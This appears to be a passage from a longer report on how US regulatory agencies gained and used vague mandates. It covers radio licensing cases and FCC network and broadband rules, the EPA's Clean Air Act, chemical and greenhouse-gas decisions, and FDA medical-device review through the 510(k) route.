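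The Commission admitted that the same reasoning applied "in a sense" to advertisers, who also used radio for private ends, but it excused them because nobody else was paying for broadcasting. This exception gave commercial stations an advantage over churches, unions and other non-profit groups, though Congress had never voted for such an advantage.

### Doctor Brinkley and Reverend Shuler

Two refusals to renew licences tested how far the Commission could judge programmes. John Brinkley ran KFKB, a very popular station in Kansas, and a hospital where he implanted goat glands in men who hoped to regain their vigour. Three times a day he read out listeners' letters, diagnosed the writers on the air and recommended his own numbered prescriptions, which druggists in his association sold for a fee. One day in April 1930 he prescribed for 44 people and sent 34 of them to buy his medicines. His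 hospital and the druggists' association supplied about nine-tenths of the station's income.

The Commission voted three to two against renewing Brinkley's licence. He argued that this was censorship, but a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1931. The court said that nobody had inspected his broadcasts in advance, and that the Commission was entitled to judge a station by its past conduct.

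The second case, which was harder, concerned Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles who used his church's station to attack judges, the Catholic Church, Jews and the board of health. He once announced that he had damaging information about an unnamed man and would reveal it unless someone contributed a hundred dollars, and several people paid. The Commission's examiner recommended renewing the station's license, but the Commission refused. The same court upheld the refusal in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932), reasoning that Shuler was still free to say what he liked but had no right to use a radio channel to say it.

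Brinkley was endangering his listeners' health, but much of Shuler's offence was his opinions. The court's distinction between banning speech in advance and punishing it afterwards is also little reassurance to a broadcaster whose licence is about to expire. The Act said that no condition should "interfere with the right of free speech by means of radio communication", but Kahn points out that the judges in the Brinkley case did not address those words.

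The regulators rarely used this power once they had won it. Brotman reports that they have granted renewals "with few exceptions", and that in its first decade the Commission's successor approved them in batches without looking at programmes. Kahn notes that in the few cases where it did refuse a station over its programmes, the station usually faced another charge as well, such as lying to the regulator.

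One reason may be that the penalty was so severe. In 1930 the Commission asked Congress for power to suspend a licence for up to 30 days, because it could only revoke a licence or refuse to renew it, and many offences deserved neither. Its successor came to rely on what Kahn calls "regulation by raised eyebrow", in which a speech or a proposed rule persuades broadcasters to change their programmes. This pressure is gentler, but it is hard to measure and even harder to appeal against. In the 1970s the industry adopted an early-evening "family viewing" period after the regulator's chairman urged it to. A federal district court held that this violated the First Amendment, because broadcasters had acted under threat of government action, but a higher court later set the ruling aside on jurisdictional grounds.

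### The network rules

The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the Federal Radio Commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also took charge of telephones and telegraphs. The radio provisions hardly changed. The FCC still had to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", which Congress still did not define.

By then networks sent the same programme by telephone line to stations across the country, and the typical broadcaster was no longer an isolated local station. The networks' contracts controlled much of what those stations could do. The Act let the FCC make "special regulations" for stations in this chain broadcasting, but did not say what the regulations should cover. The FCC began an investigation in 1938, heard 96 witnesses over 73 days and issued its rules in 1941.

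The investigation found, for example, that the Mutual network had exclusive rights to the 1939 World Series, but some towns had only stations under contract to its larger rivals, NBC and CBS. The rivals invoked clauses that barred their affiliates from carrying another network's programmes, so thousands of people could not hear the games. The FCC's rules prohibited such clauses, limited affiliation contracts to two years and protected a station's right to reject network programmes. The FCC applied the rules to the networks indirectly, by refusing a licence to any station that signed a forbidden contract.

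NBC and CBS sued. They argued that the FCC could deal only with technical matters such as interference, and that if "public interest" meant more than that, it was too vague to be constitutional. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 1943. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Act made the FCC more than a traffic officer, because it also gave the agency "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". When two qualified people want the same channel, the FCC can't choose between them on purely technical grounds. The Court also held that the purpose of the Act and the nature of radio gave the phrase enough meaning. Congress had been legislating for a field "both new and dynamic", and a list of specific abuses would have defeated its aims.

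Justice Frank Murphy dissented, not because he objected to the aims of the rules but because he thought the Court was giving the FCC a power that Congress had not given it. He had a point about the statute's text, which does not mention exclusive contracts. But the majority's reading made the mandate last, since it let the FCC respond to a business practice that had barely begun in 1927.

### Whose interest?

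The figures from the network investigation are also the best evidence for the charge that the industry had captured its regulator. At the end of 1938, about half of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with a national network, and those stations used more than 97 per cent of all night-time broadcasting power. NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85 per cent and held the licences of 14 clear-channel stations running at the 50-kilowatt maximum.

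In 1928 the Federal Radio Commission denied that it favoured the networks. It said it gave the best channels to stations with good equipment, a good record and a large audience, and that many of them joined a network only afterwards. For example, it raised the power of a station in Superior, Wisconsin, so that President Coolidge would have good reception at his summer home, and the station then joined a network. This may well be true, but the test would have favoured the big companies even if nobody had lobbied for it, because good equipment costs money and a network was bound to want the strongest stations.

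The Commission had seen the danger, and in September 1928 it ordered stations that carried network programmes on cleared channels to be at least 300 miles apart, except for one hour each evening. It postponed the order after what it called a storm of protest from listeners, and later rescinded it.

S. E. Frost's *Education's Own Stations* (1937) found that only 38 of the 202 licences that educational institutions had received since 1921 survived at the start of 1937. The count starts six years before the Commission existed, so it includes stations that had already closed for other reasons. Robert McChesney, a historian of American media, blamed General Order 40 for much of the decline. In his account, educators, unions and religious groups fought the commercial system for years and lost in 1934, when the Senate voted down a proposal to reserve a quarter of all channels for non-profit stations.

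The economist Thomas Hazlett argues that radio licensing was a bargain between established broadcasters and politicians from the beginning. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein 2003) summarises his argument from *The Rationality of U. S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett 1990). In 1926 an Illinois judge ordered a new station to keep its signal 50 kilocycles away from an established station's, ruling that the older station had a prior right to its frequency. Hazlett argues that courts could have ended the interference between stations by enforcing such rights, much as they do for land. In his view, Congress knew this but chose licensing because it protected established broadcasters from new competitors and gave politicians influence over a powerful medium.

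Hazlett was correcting Ronald Coase, who had argued in 1959 that Congress regulated radio by mistake. Coase thought legislators had not realized that a market could ration frequencies like any other scarce resource.

Moss and Fein defend the legislators against both men. In their reading of the debates, members of Congress worried less about efficiency than about political power. If frequencies became private property, a few owners might buy them all and control what the public heard. Newspapers posed no such danger because anyone could start another one. This explains why Congress treated radio so differently from other industries whose owners would also have liked protection, which Hazlett's theory does not explain well.

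But even if Congress's motives in 1927 were sincere, the Commission may not have done what Congress intended. If Congress feared that a few companies would dominate the air, its policy had failed by 1938. Hazlett (2014), in a second article, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, treats the 1934 re-enactment as key evidence of what Congress had intended, since legislators had by then seen seven years of results. The re-enactment does suggest that they found those results acceptable, but the FCC used the same law against the networks in 1941.

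Commercial interests were involved in that episode too. Mutual, the weakest of the three national networks, asked the FCC to amend two of the new rules and defended the rules in the Supreme Court. One of its lawyers was Louis Caldwell, who had represented the *Chicago Tribune* and several stations before he became the Commission's general counsel. The rules helped Mutual, but they also let more people hear the World Series. On this evidence, early radio regulation greatly benefited large broadcasters, but there is much less proof that they caused the policies that favoured them, or that the public would have been better off without a regulator.

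### Cable and broadband

The FCC easily extended the public interest standard to television. In 1949 it used the standard to require broadcasters to cover public controversies and give both sides. The Supreme Court upheld this policy, called the fairness doctrine, in 1969, and the FCC dropped it in 1987 under the same standard. Brotman quotes former commissioner Ervin Dugan as saying that successive leaders of the agency had "oscillated wildly between enthusiasm for the public interest standard and distaste for it."

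Cable television was harder to regulate because it did not use the airwaves to reach homes and so needed no broadcasting licence. The FCC worried that cable systems would import programmes from distant cities and draw viewers away from local stations. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), the Supreme Court let the FCC restrict systems that brought Los Angeles stations to San Diego. The Act covered interstate communication by wire as well as radio, and the Court allowed regulation of cable that was "reasonably ancillary" to the FCC's duties over broadcasting. The FCC could now apply its mandate to a new technology, but the immediate effect was to protect established broadcasters from a rival.

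This borrowed authority had limits. In 1972 the Court upheld, by a single vote, a rule requiring larger cable systems to produce programmes of their own. In *FCC v. Midwest Video Corp.* (1979) it struck down rules requiring them to set aside channels for the public, schools and local government, because those rules treated cable companies as common carriers, which must carry anyone's messages, and the 1934 Act barred the FCC from treating broadcasters that way. Kahn traces that provision to the *Great Lakes* decision. An idea that the first Commission had worked out for itself in 1929 thus became law and, fifty years later, limited what its successor could do. Congress gave the FCC express authority over cable in 1984.

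The argument over broadband internet was about which of two statutory categories it belonged in. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes a "telecommunications service", which carries users' messages and has common-carrier duties, from an "information service", which the FCC can regulate only lightly. Rules against blocking or slowing particular websites, known as net neutrality, came to depend on classifying broadband as a telecommunications service. The FCC changed broadband's classification three times.

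| Year of decision | FCC's label for broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service (cable broadband only) | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Appeals court upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | Appeals court upheld most of it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit set it aside in January 2025 |

Republican majorities on the FCC chose the label that brought lighter regulation and Democratic majorities chose the one that brought heavier regulation, although the statutory definitions stayed the same. This is coalitional drift, and it left internet providers with rules that might last only until the next presidential election. Courts could uphold either label because they deferred to any reasonable reading of the statute by the agency. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* in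 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then interpreted the statute without deferring to the FCC and decided that broadband was an information service.

In August 2025 the advocacy groups that had defended the 2024 rules said they would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The case did not cover state net neutrality laws such as California's. A future FCC that wants to restore the stricter classification can no longer do so by vote alone. It would have to persuade another court to read the statute differently, or Congress to pass a new one.

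## How did the EPA, founded without a statute of its own, acquire its mandate?

Unlike the radio regulators, whose founding statute contained a vague standard, the EPA had no founding statute. In early 1970 the Department of the Interior ran the federal water pollution programme, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare ran the air pollution programme, and the Department of Agriculture registered pesticides. President Nixon moved these programmes and parts of several others under one administrator.

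Nixon created the EPA through a reorganisation plan, which then took effect unless either chamber of Congress voted against it within 60 days. The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970) creates the administrator's post, allows a deputy and up to five assistants, and lists the functions that move to them. It does not include a statement of the agency's purpose. Nixon described that purpose, abating pollution, in a message to Congress that had no legal force. He also said that Congress might well need to pass further legislation once the agency was running.

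The Ash Council (1970), a panel that advised Nixon on the organisation of government, had wanted a firmer mandate. It argued that no existing department could set pollution standards fairly, because each would favour its own mission, and that a new agency's objectives "must be plainly set out". It proposed that the EPA absorb the Council on Environmental Quality, a small advisory body whose duties Congress had just written into law, and add the power to set and enforce standards. Nixon kept the two bodies separate, so the EPA did not inherit even the advisory body's statement of purpose.

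### Enforcement before legislation

William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, had taken polluters to court as a lawyer for the state of Indiana. In the agency's oral history *William D. Ruckelshaus* (1993), he recalled taking two other young agencies as warnings. NASA had one narrow goal, reaching the moon, and struggled to find another afterwards. The federal anti-poverty office had a goal so broad that nobody could see much progress. He wanted goals that the EPA could reach without running out of them.

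He started with enforcement, because he thought the public needed proof that the government was serious. A week after taking office he told a meeting of mayors that Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit had 180 days to stop violating water quality standards. In its first year the agency referred 152 cases to the Department of Justice, most of them about water, as Williams recounts in *The Guardian* (1993), an official history.

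The existing water pollution law was weak, so the EPA used an 1899 law against dumping refuse in rivers. Ruckelshaus admitted in *Environmental Regulation* (1988) that this produced "such savage logic" as treating hot water from power plants as refuse. Congress replaced this improvised approach with the Clean Water Act in 1972.

The agency's independence was improvised too, since no law protected the administrator from the president who had appointed him. In September 1971 a federal judge ordered Armco Steel to stop discharging cyanide and other poisons into the Houston Ship Channel. Armco's president complained to Nixon, the company warned that 300 people would lose their jobs immediately, and a White House aide pressed the EPA to propose a 60-day delay. The EPA's head of enforcement telephoned his regional staff, with another aide listening in, and learned that Armco had planned the layoffs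 before the EPA acted. A newspaper then reported that Armco had contributed to Nixon's campaign, and the company agreed to install treatment equipment. Armco's attempt to influence the regulator failed only because of the telephone call and the newspaper report.

The EPA also inherited staff, who brought their opinions with them. In March 1971 Ruckelshaus declined to suspend the pesticide DDT immediately. Critics suspected that a congressman with power over the agency's budget had pressured him. Williams instead blames the advice of pesticide staff from the Department of Agriculture, who had defended DDT in their old jobs. After long hearings and two expert reports, Ruckelshaus banned almost all uses of DDT in June 1972.

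He was also free to hire 2,000 people of his own choosing. When he returned to run the agency in 1983, after a period of turmoil, he asked at large staff meetings who had been there from the beginning, and sometimes as many as two-thirds stood up. These long-serving staff resemble the expert zealots in Gailmard and Patty's model.

### What the Clean Air Act makes the agency do

Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 in the month the EPA opened. The act and its 1977 amendments give the agency a sequence of duties. The history of lead, which cars and smelters released into the air, shows how these duties work.

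The first duty is to list each pollutant that comes from many or varied sources and, in the administrator's judgement, contributes to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. Within a year of listing a pollutant, the EPA has to publish the scientific evidence on its effects and propose national standards. The agency accepted that lead was dangerous but preferred to restrict leaded petrol, and argued that it could choose whether to list lead. An environmental group sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court held that once the EPA accepted that a pollutant met the test, it had to list it.

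The EPA must then set a standard that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety". For lead, it took 30 micrograms per decilitre of blood as the highest safe level for a child, and calculated that an average of 15 would keep 99.5 per cent of children below it. Food, water and other sources already contributed about 12, which left 3 for air. Each microgram per cubic metre of air added about 2 to the level in blood, so the standard in 1978 was:

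(15 − 12) ÷ 2 = 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre

Lead companies argued that the agency should have considered whether industry could afford to comply. An appeals court rejected the argument in 1980, and in 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards. States can consider cost later, when they decide which sources to control to meet the standards. The health test is less exact than it sounds, because some pollutants have no known safe level. Any standard above zero for those pollutants leaves some risk, and the EPA has to decide how much is acceptable while presenting its decision as a scientific one.

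Since 1977 the Act has also required the EPA to review the evidence and the standards every five years. The agency let the lead review lapse after about 1990, although scientists were finding harm to children at much lower levels. Anyone may bring a citizen suit against the administrator for failing to perform a compulsory duty, and a court can order the agency to act and to pay the legal costs. A Missouri group sued in 2004, a judge set a timetable, and in 2008 the EPA cut the lead standard to 0.15, a tenth of the old figure. Citizen suits are a form of the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described, backed by court orders. The court could set a deadline for the EPA's decision but could not dictate the standard.

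A committee of seven scientific advisers makes that freedom harder to abuse, because the EPA must explain any important departure from their advice. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A court found the explanation inadequate in 2009, and the EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012. But the EPA's administrator appoints the committee, and new administrations dismissed all its members in 2021 and 2025.

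Congress also set deadlines, giving the EPA about four months from the Act's passage to issue its first air standards. Ruckelshaus was struck by how little science the agency had to work with. When he returned in the 1980s and reviewed a new standard for particles, much of the health evidence came from the same studies, since requiring a review does not fund new research.

The boldest deadline required car manufacturers to cut exhaust emissions by 90 per cent in about five years, with technology that did not yet exist. They adopted the catalytic converter, which cut emissions from 1975 models by about 85 per cent. Ruckelshaus thought the deadline worked partly because the industry was concentrated and Japanese companies had testified that they could comply. In his view, Congress then used the same method for scattered sources, such as farms, where it often made no sense.

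Deadlines also failed where compliance depended on ordinary drivers. To meet the air standards in Los Angeles, the EPA proposed a surcharge, rising to $450 a year, on each of more than 90,000 downtown parking spaces. Businesses, unions and local officials protested, and the agency backed down.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covered far more but imposed much weaker duties. It applied to almost every industrial chemical outside the laws on pesticides, food, drugs and a few other products. But Congress let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without any tests. To require tests, the EPA usually had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which was hard to do without test results.

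Restricting an existing chemical was harder still. The agency had to show an "unreasonable risk", which meant weighing the harm against the chemical's benefits. It then had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. It also had to support its decision with "substantial evidence", a more demanding test than courts usually apply to rules.

Asbestos should have been an easy case, since its link to cancer was well established. The EPA worked on a rule for ten years and banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. The judges held that the EPA should have calculated the costs and benefits of milder measures before choosing a ban, though they did not deny that asbestos was dangerous. They also objected that for some products the EPA was willing to impose costs of $200 million to $300 million to save about seven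 lives over 13 years.

The judges had a reasonable point about those products, but few agencies would have the resources to make such calculations for every use of every chemical. In the Act's first forty years, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals: PCBs, chlorofluorocarbons in aerosols, dioxin in certain wastes, hexavalent chromium in cooling systems, and asbestos. Congress itself had ordered the PCB restrictions.

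Congress rewrote the Act in 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" test. The EPA must now work through existing chemicals in order of priority and decide, without considering cost, whether each one poses an unreasonable risk. If a chemical does, the agency must restrict it, and weighs costs only when choosing how. The EPA has three years to complete each evaluation, with a possible six-month extension, and should normally issue a final rule within two more years. It can also order tests more easily, charge companies fees and keep a new chemical off the market until the agency has made a finding about the chemical's safety.

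The agency finished evaluating the first ten chemicals by January 2021, mostly late. In 2024 alone it issued final rules on five of them, as many as it had in forty years under the previous law. One rule banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, nearly 35 years after its first attempt at a ban, though some factories have up to 12 years to stop using it. The reform removed the main legal obstacle, but at ten or twenty chemicals at a time, the agency will take a long time to evaluate the roughly 42,000 in active use.

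### Greenhouse gases and an open clause

Climate change tested whether the Clean Air Act could cover a problem that its drafters had barely considered. Section 202 requires the EPA to set standards for "any air pollutant" from new motor vehicles that, in the administrator's judgement, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This criterion is open-ended, but the EPA must regulate any pollutant that the administrator finds meets it.

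Environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. It refused in 2003, saying that these gases were not air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that regulating them would be bad policy even if they were. Massachusetts and others sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The Act defines an air pollutant to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the air, and the majority thought Congress had chosen broad words to provide "the flexibility necessary to forestall" obsolescence. The majority also held that the EPA could decline to act only for reasons related to the statutory question of whether the gases endangered people. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought the agency could reasonably put off that judgement, and could read "air pollution" as referring to the air near the ground.

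The Court left the EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases were dangerous. The agency found that they were in December 2009, in a decision known as the endangerment finding, and its first greenhouse gas standards applied to cars of model year 2012. The open clause let the EPA regulate a new problem without a new statute, but only after more than a decade and a Supreme Court case.

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) rests on a different reading of the same legal text, not on a new judgement about climate science. It argues that the agency never had the authority, and that *Massachusetts* did not require it to start such a programme.

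| Words in section 202 | The EPA in 2026 | Defenders of the 2009 finding |
|---|---|---|
| "air pollution" | Pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure | Any pollution of the air, including the kind that alters the climate |
| "cause, or contribute to" | The vehicles' own emissions must be linked to the danger, without relying on foreign emissions | A share of a global problem is enough, even a small one |
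| "in his judgment" | The administrator must assess the danger and set the standards together | The administrator judges the danger first, and the duty to set standards follows |

The EPA also argues that a decision this large needs clearer permission from Congress, a principle the Supreme Court applied to power plants in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It calls the standards futile because, by its estimate, ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by about 0.037 °C and sea level rise by 1.4 centimetres by 2100.

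The defenders have the stronger case on "air pollution", because the 1970 Act lists effects on "weather" and "climate" among the effects on welfare. The EPA's argument about contribution is harder to dismiss, since the Act sets no minimum contribution. In 2009 the agency estimated that American vehicles produced 4.3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. But if that share is too small to regulate, so is the share of almost any single industry in any country. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, when it decided that Massachusetts had a right to sue. It reasoned that governments rarely solve large problems in one step.

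The EPA's choice of argument affects how long the repeal could last. The agency had also proposed to withdraw the finding on scientific grounds, but dropped this argument. A later administrator could have reversed a scientific judgement by making a new one, but if the courts agree that the Act does not cover climate change, restoring the finding would require a new law from Congress.

The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026. Seventeen health and environmental groups had already challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, and so had 18 young activists. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) lists 24 states, along with cities and counties, in another petition. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the young activists asked the court in May to suspend the repeal while the case continues.

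Much of the dispute since then has been about procedure. In June, environmental and health groups complained that the agency had not followed the proper steps (Chemnick, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*, 2026). In a July motion quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), the challengers argued that the EPA had replaced its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule, using methods it had not previously disclosed. They asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the agency could redo the work. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects them of trying to delay a ruling until a new president takes office in 2029. As of early December, the court had not issued a final decision (Johansson, *GHG Standards Repeal*, 2026).

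### What the EPA lost and gained

The Ash Council had wanted the EPA to organise itself by function, with one office setting standards for all kinds of pollution and another enforcing them. It reasoned that pollution moves between air, water and land. A factory that cleans its smoke may be left with solid waste that poisons a river. Ruckelshaus planned to reach this structure in three stages but never carried out the third. Congress had written separate laws for air and water, with separate duties and deadlines, and reorganising again would have taken effort away from enforcement.

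Different congressional committees also oversaw the separate laws. The EPA at first reported to 15 committees. Ruckelshaus asked the chairmen to consolidate them, and each chairman agreed on condition that he himself kept control. By the early 1990s there were about 50. The committees that gave the agency new duties did not provide its funding, and Ruckelshaus repeatedly had to tell them that it could not afford what they had required.

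Nobody was responsible for weighing the EPA's duties against one another. In 1987 about 75 of the agency's own managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by risk, and found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the risks. Indoor air pollution, for example, ranked high but received little attention. Voters' fears had shaped Congress's priorities, which in turn had shaped the agency's. A single statute might have let the EPA move money and staff to the worst problems, though it would also have given an administrator more freedom to neglect the unpopular ones.

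In return, opponents had no single law to attack. The 1991 court ruling that struck down the asbestos ban did not affect the Clean Air Act. According to Foley's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*, the 2026 repeal left in place the limits on other pollutants from vehicles and the greenhouse gas limits on power plants and factories. The EPA needed a separate rule in September 2026 to repeal most of its carbon standards for power plants, and Johansson reports that this led to another set of lawsuits.

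Separate statutes gave little protection where their duties were weak, as the forty years of inaction on chemicals show. The Clean Air Act held up better because it set out what the EPA had to do next and let outsiders sue if the agency did not do it. But the EPA relied on the same budget and staff to carry out all its statutes, and in the early 1980s the Reagan administration cut both heavily without repealing any of the laws.

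## How did the FDA's authority over medical devices grow, and where did it slip?

In 1976, Congress passed both the Toxic Substances Control Act and the main American law on medical devices. Both laws let existing products stay on sale without proof of safety. The device law also let a manufacturer sell a new product without that proof if it was similar enough to an old one. The people who negotiated this shortcut expected it to matter less as the FDA caught up with its work, but fifty years later nearly all the devices the FDA reviews still go through it.

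### Devices under the 1938 Act

The FDA first gained authority over devices through the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which prohibited the sale of mislabelled or adulterated devices. At the time, newspapers and radio stations were carrying advertisements for quack machines. Companies had to submit new drugs to the FDA before selling them, but not new devices. If a device turned out to be useless or dangerous, the FDA had to go to court to remove it from the market.

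The Act defined drugs and devices in almost the same words, as things intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. A device was an instrument, apparatus or contrivance, and the definition of a drug excluded it. Senator Bennett Champ Clark had objected to regulating machines as drugs, complaining that Congress might as well declare a sheep's tail to be a leg (quoted in O'Reilly, 2019, *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*).

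Thirty years later the courts did something similar when the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. An Article of Drug, BACTO-UNIDISK* (1969) that a paper disc containing an antibiotic was a drug. Laboratories placed the disc on a culture grown from a patient's infection, and a clear ring around it showed that the antibiotic worked. Hospitals complained that the discs were unreliable, which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong medicine. In 1960 the FDA began to require tests of every batch before sale, a power it had only over drugs. The Supreme Court's ruling rejected the view of the trial judge, who had pointed out that the disc never touched a patient and thought it "ridiculous and contrary to common sense" to call it a drug.

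Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel from 1971 to 1975, said in the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010) that either the FDA would now classify as drugs the devices it most wanted to control, or Congress would have to write a device law. Stretching the definition of a drug to cover devices filled a gap, but crudely, because a product faced either the full drug process or no review at all.

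### The Cooper Committee and the Dalkon Shield

President Kennedy proposed a device law in 1962, along with a stricter drug law. Congress was responding to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects, so it passed only the drug law. It promised to deal with devices the following year but took 14 years to do so.

After the 1969 ruling, the Nixon administration appointed a committee under Theodore Cooper, who ran the government's heart research institute. The committee searched the medical literature and found about 10,000 injuries from devices over ten years. According to *The FDA*, a textbook chapter, 731 of them were fatal (O'Reilly gives 751). Heart valves, pacemakers and intrauterine contraceptives caused most of the injuries. In 1970 the committee recommended sorting devices into three classes by the amount of control each needed. It rejected the model used for drugs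 because manufacturers continually modify devices.

The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that went on sale in 1970, made the case for legislation much more urgent. An unusual number of its users became pregnant or developed serious infections, and a few died. In 1973 some General Electric pacemaker parts failed, killing patients in Florida, the home state of Paul Rogers, who chaired the House health subcommittee.

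Before the law passed, Hutt and two successive FDA commissioners drew up an inventory of about 8,000 devices, set up expert panels to classify them and created a bureau to run the work. They had no clear authority for any of this and did it partly to get the attention of the House of Representatives. The House took notice, and Hutt then spent two months rewriting the bill with two congressional lawyers and a representative of the drug industry.

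### Three classes and two routes to market

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 followed the Cooper Committee's plan. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need only general controls, including good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as powered bone drills, had to meet performance standards as well. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, support life or carry a potentially unreasonable risk. The FDA assigns each type of device to a class, and the Amendments required it to consult expert panels first.

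A new class III device needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with data from patients. The negotiators also had to decide what to do about class III devices already in use. Hutt recalled that they studied three earlier laws. A 1958 law gave every existing food additive three years to win approval, but this proved impossible and Congress had to extend the deadline twice. A 1960 law on colour additives let the FDA grant unlimited extensions, and 50 years later some additives were still awaiting a decision. The 1962 drug law left the FDA with 8,000 old applications to review, and 20 products were still unresolved in 2010.

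The negotiators therefore let old class III devices stay on sale until the FDA called for evidence, and set no date by which it had to do so. This avoided an impossible deadline, but if new devices faced a long review and old ones did not, the manufacturers of old devices would have the market to themselves. So the Act gave the same treatment to any new device that was "substantially equivalent" to one sold before 28 May 1976.

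Under section 510(k), the manufacturer had to notify the FDA 90 days before selling such a device. The older device it compares its own to is called the predicate. Hutt said the negotiators wrote section 510(k) to require reporting, so that the FDA would know what was on the market and could decide what to examine first. The section did not give the FDA power to approve anything.

O'Reilly was the junior member of the industry's negotiating team and worked for Procter & Gamble. Shortly before the deadline, the company's Memphis factory sent a few cases of hospital gowns and tubes to a warehouse 38 minutes away in Mississippi. Because they had crossed a state line in time, they counted as "old" devices. O'Reilly's memoir is an interested party's account, but he concedes two points against his own side: the industry team drafted the approval process in a way that favoured experienced, well-funded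 companies, and the lack of a deadline for old devices was a failing.

### How the temporary route became the main one

O'Reilly remembers equivalence as a temporary measure. The negotiators expected the FDA to write standards for class II quickly, and expected manufacturers of new devices to petition for the right class. But the FDA did not get the money for this work. In 1970 it had employed only one professional for device questions, and by O'Reilly's account the classification work took until about 1988. In the meantime, reviewers could at least compare a new device with an old one.

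According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval in the 1980s and 20 hours on a 510(k) review. Manufacturers also had good reason to prefer the 510(k) route because a notice cost them $50 to $2,000, while premarket approval cost $111,000 to $828,000 per device, according to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case before the Supreme Court did.

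By 1983 about 1,100 new class III devices had reached the market, nearly 1,000 of them as equivalents of older devices. In 1990 the share was still 80 per cent.

Medtronic v. Lohr shows that the FDA could find a device equivalent to older ones without judging it safe. In October 1982 Medtronic told the FDA that it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. By the end of November the FDA had found the lead equivalent to older ones, while warning that it was not endorsing the lead's safety. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Three years later her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Medtronic argued that federal regulation barred her from suing under state law. The Supreme Court let her claims go ahead because the FDA had never judged whether the lead's design was safe.

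Congress had meant to give the FDA less leeway than this. Rogers said in 1981 that the aim had been to be "so specific in language that less discretion was left to the agency", and the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) notes that the 1976 amendments more than doubled the length of the 1938 Act. But most of that detail concerned a route that few manufacturers took. The amendments did not define "substantially equivalent", which nobody had considered a very important phrase. It came to determine which devices Americans used.

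The imbalance lasted. Congress asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study five years of FDA decisions, and GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) counted the submissions.

| Submissions reviewed, 2003–2007 | Number | Share cleared or approved |
|---|---|---|
| Class I and II, by 510(k) | 13,199 | 90% |
| Class III, by 510(k) | 342 | 67% |
| Class III, original premarket approval | 217 | 78% |

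More than thirty years after the Act, the FDA was still reviewing more class III submissions by comparison with earlier devices than through original applications for approval. It also reviewed 784 applications to change class III devices it had already approved. About two-thirds of the devices that manufacturers listed with the FDA in those years, mostly simple ones such as reading glasses, were exempt from both kinds of review.

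### From a hernia mesh to the pelvic floor

A new device may cite a predicate that reached the market by citing another, and so on back to 1976. One such chain began with Mersilene, a polyester mesh for repairing hernias. Mersilene was on sale before the Act, so its manufacturer never had to prove to the FDA that it worked. A later product, the ProteGen sling, used Mersilene as its predicate, although nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor (*Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*). Manufacturers of other pelvic meshes then cited ProteGen. Surgeons quickly adopted these meshes, before full trial results were available.

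At each step the FDA compared a product with the one before it, and nobody had to show that a material suitable for an abdominal wall was suitable for the pelvic floor. Some women suffered permanent injuries. In 2016 the FDA moved mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina from class II to class III, which finally required manufacturers to supply evidence of safety.

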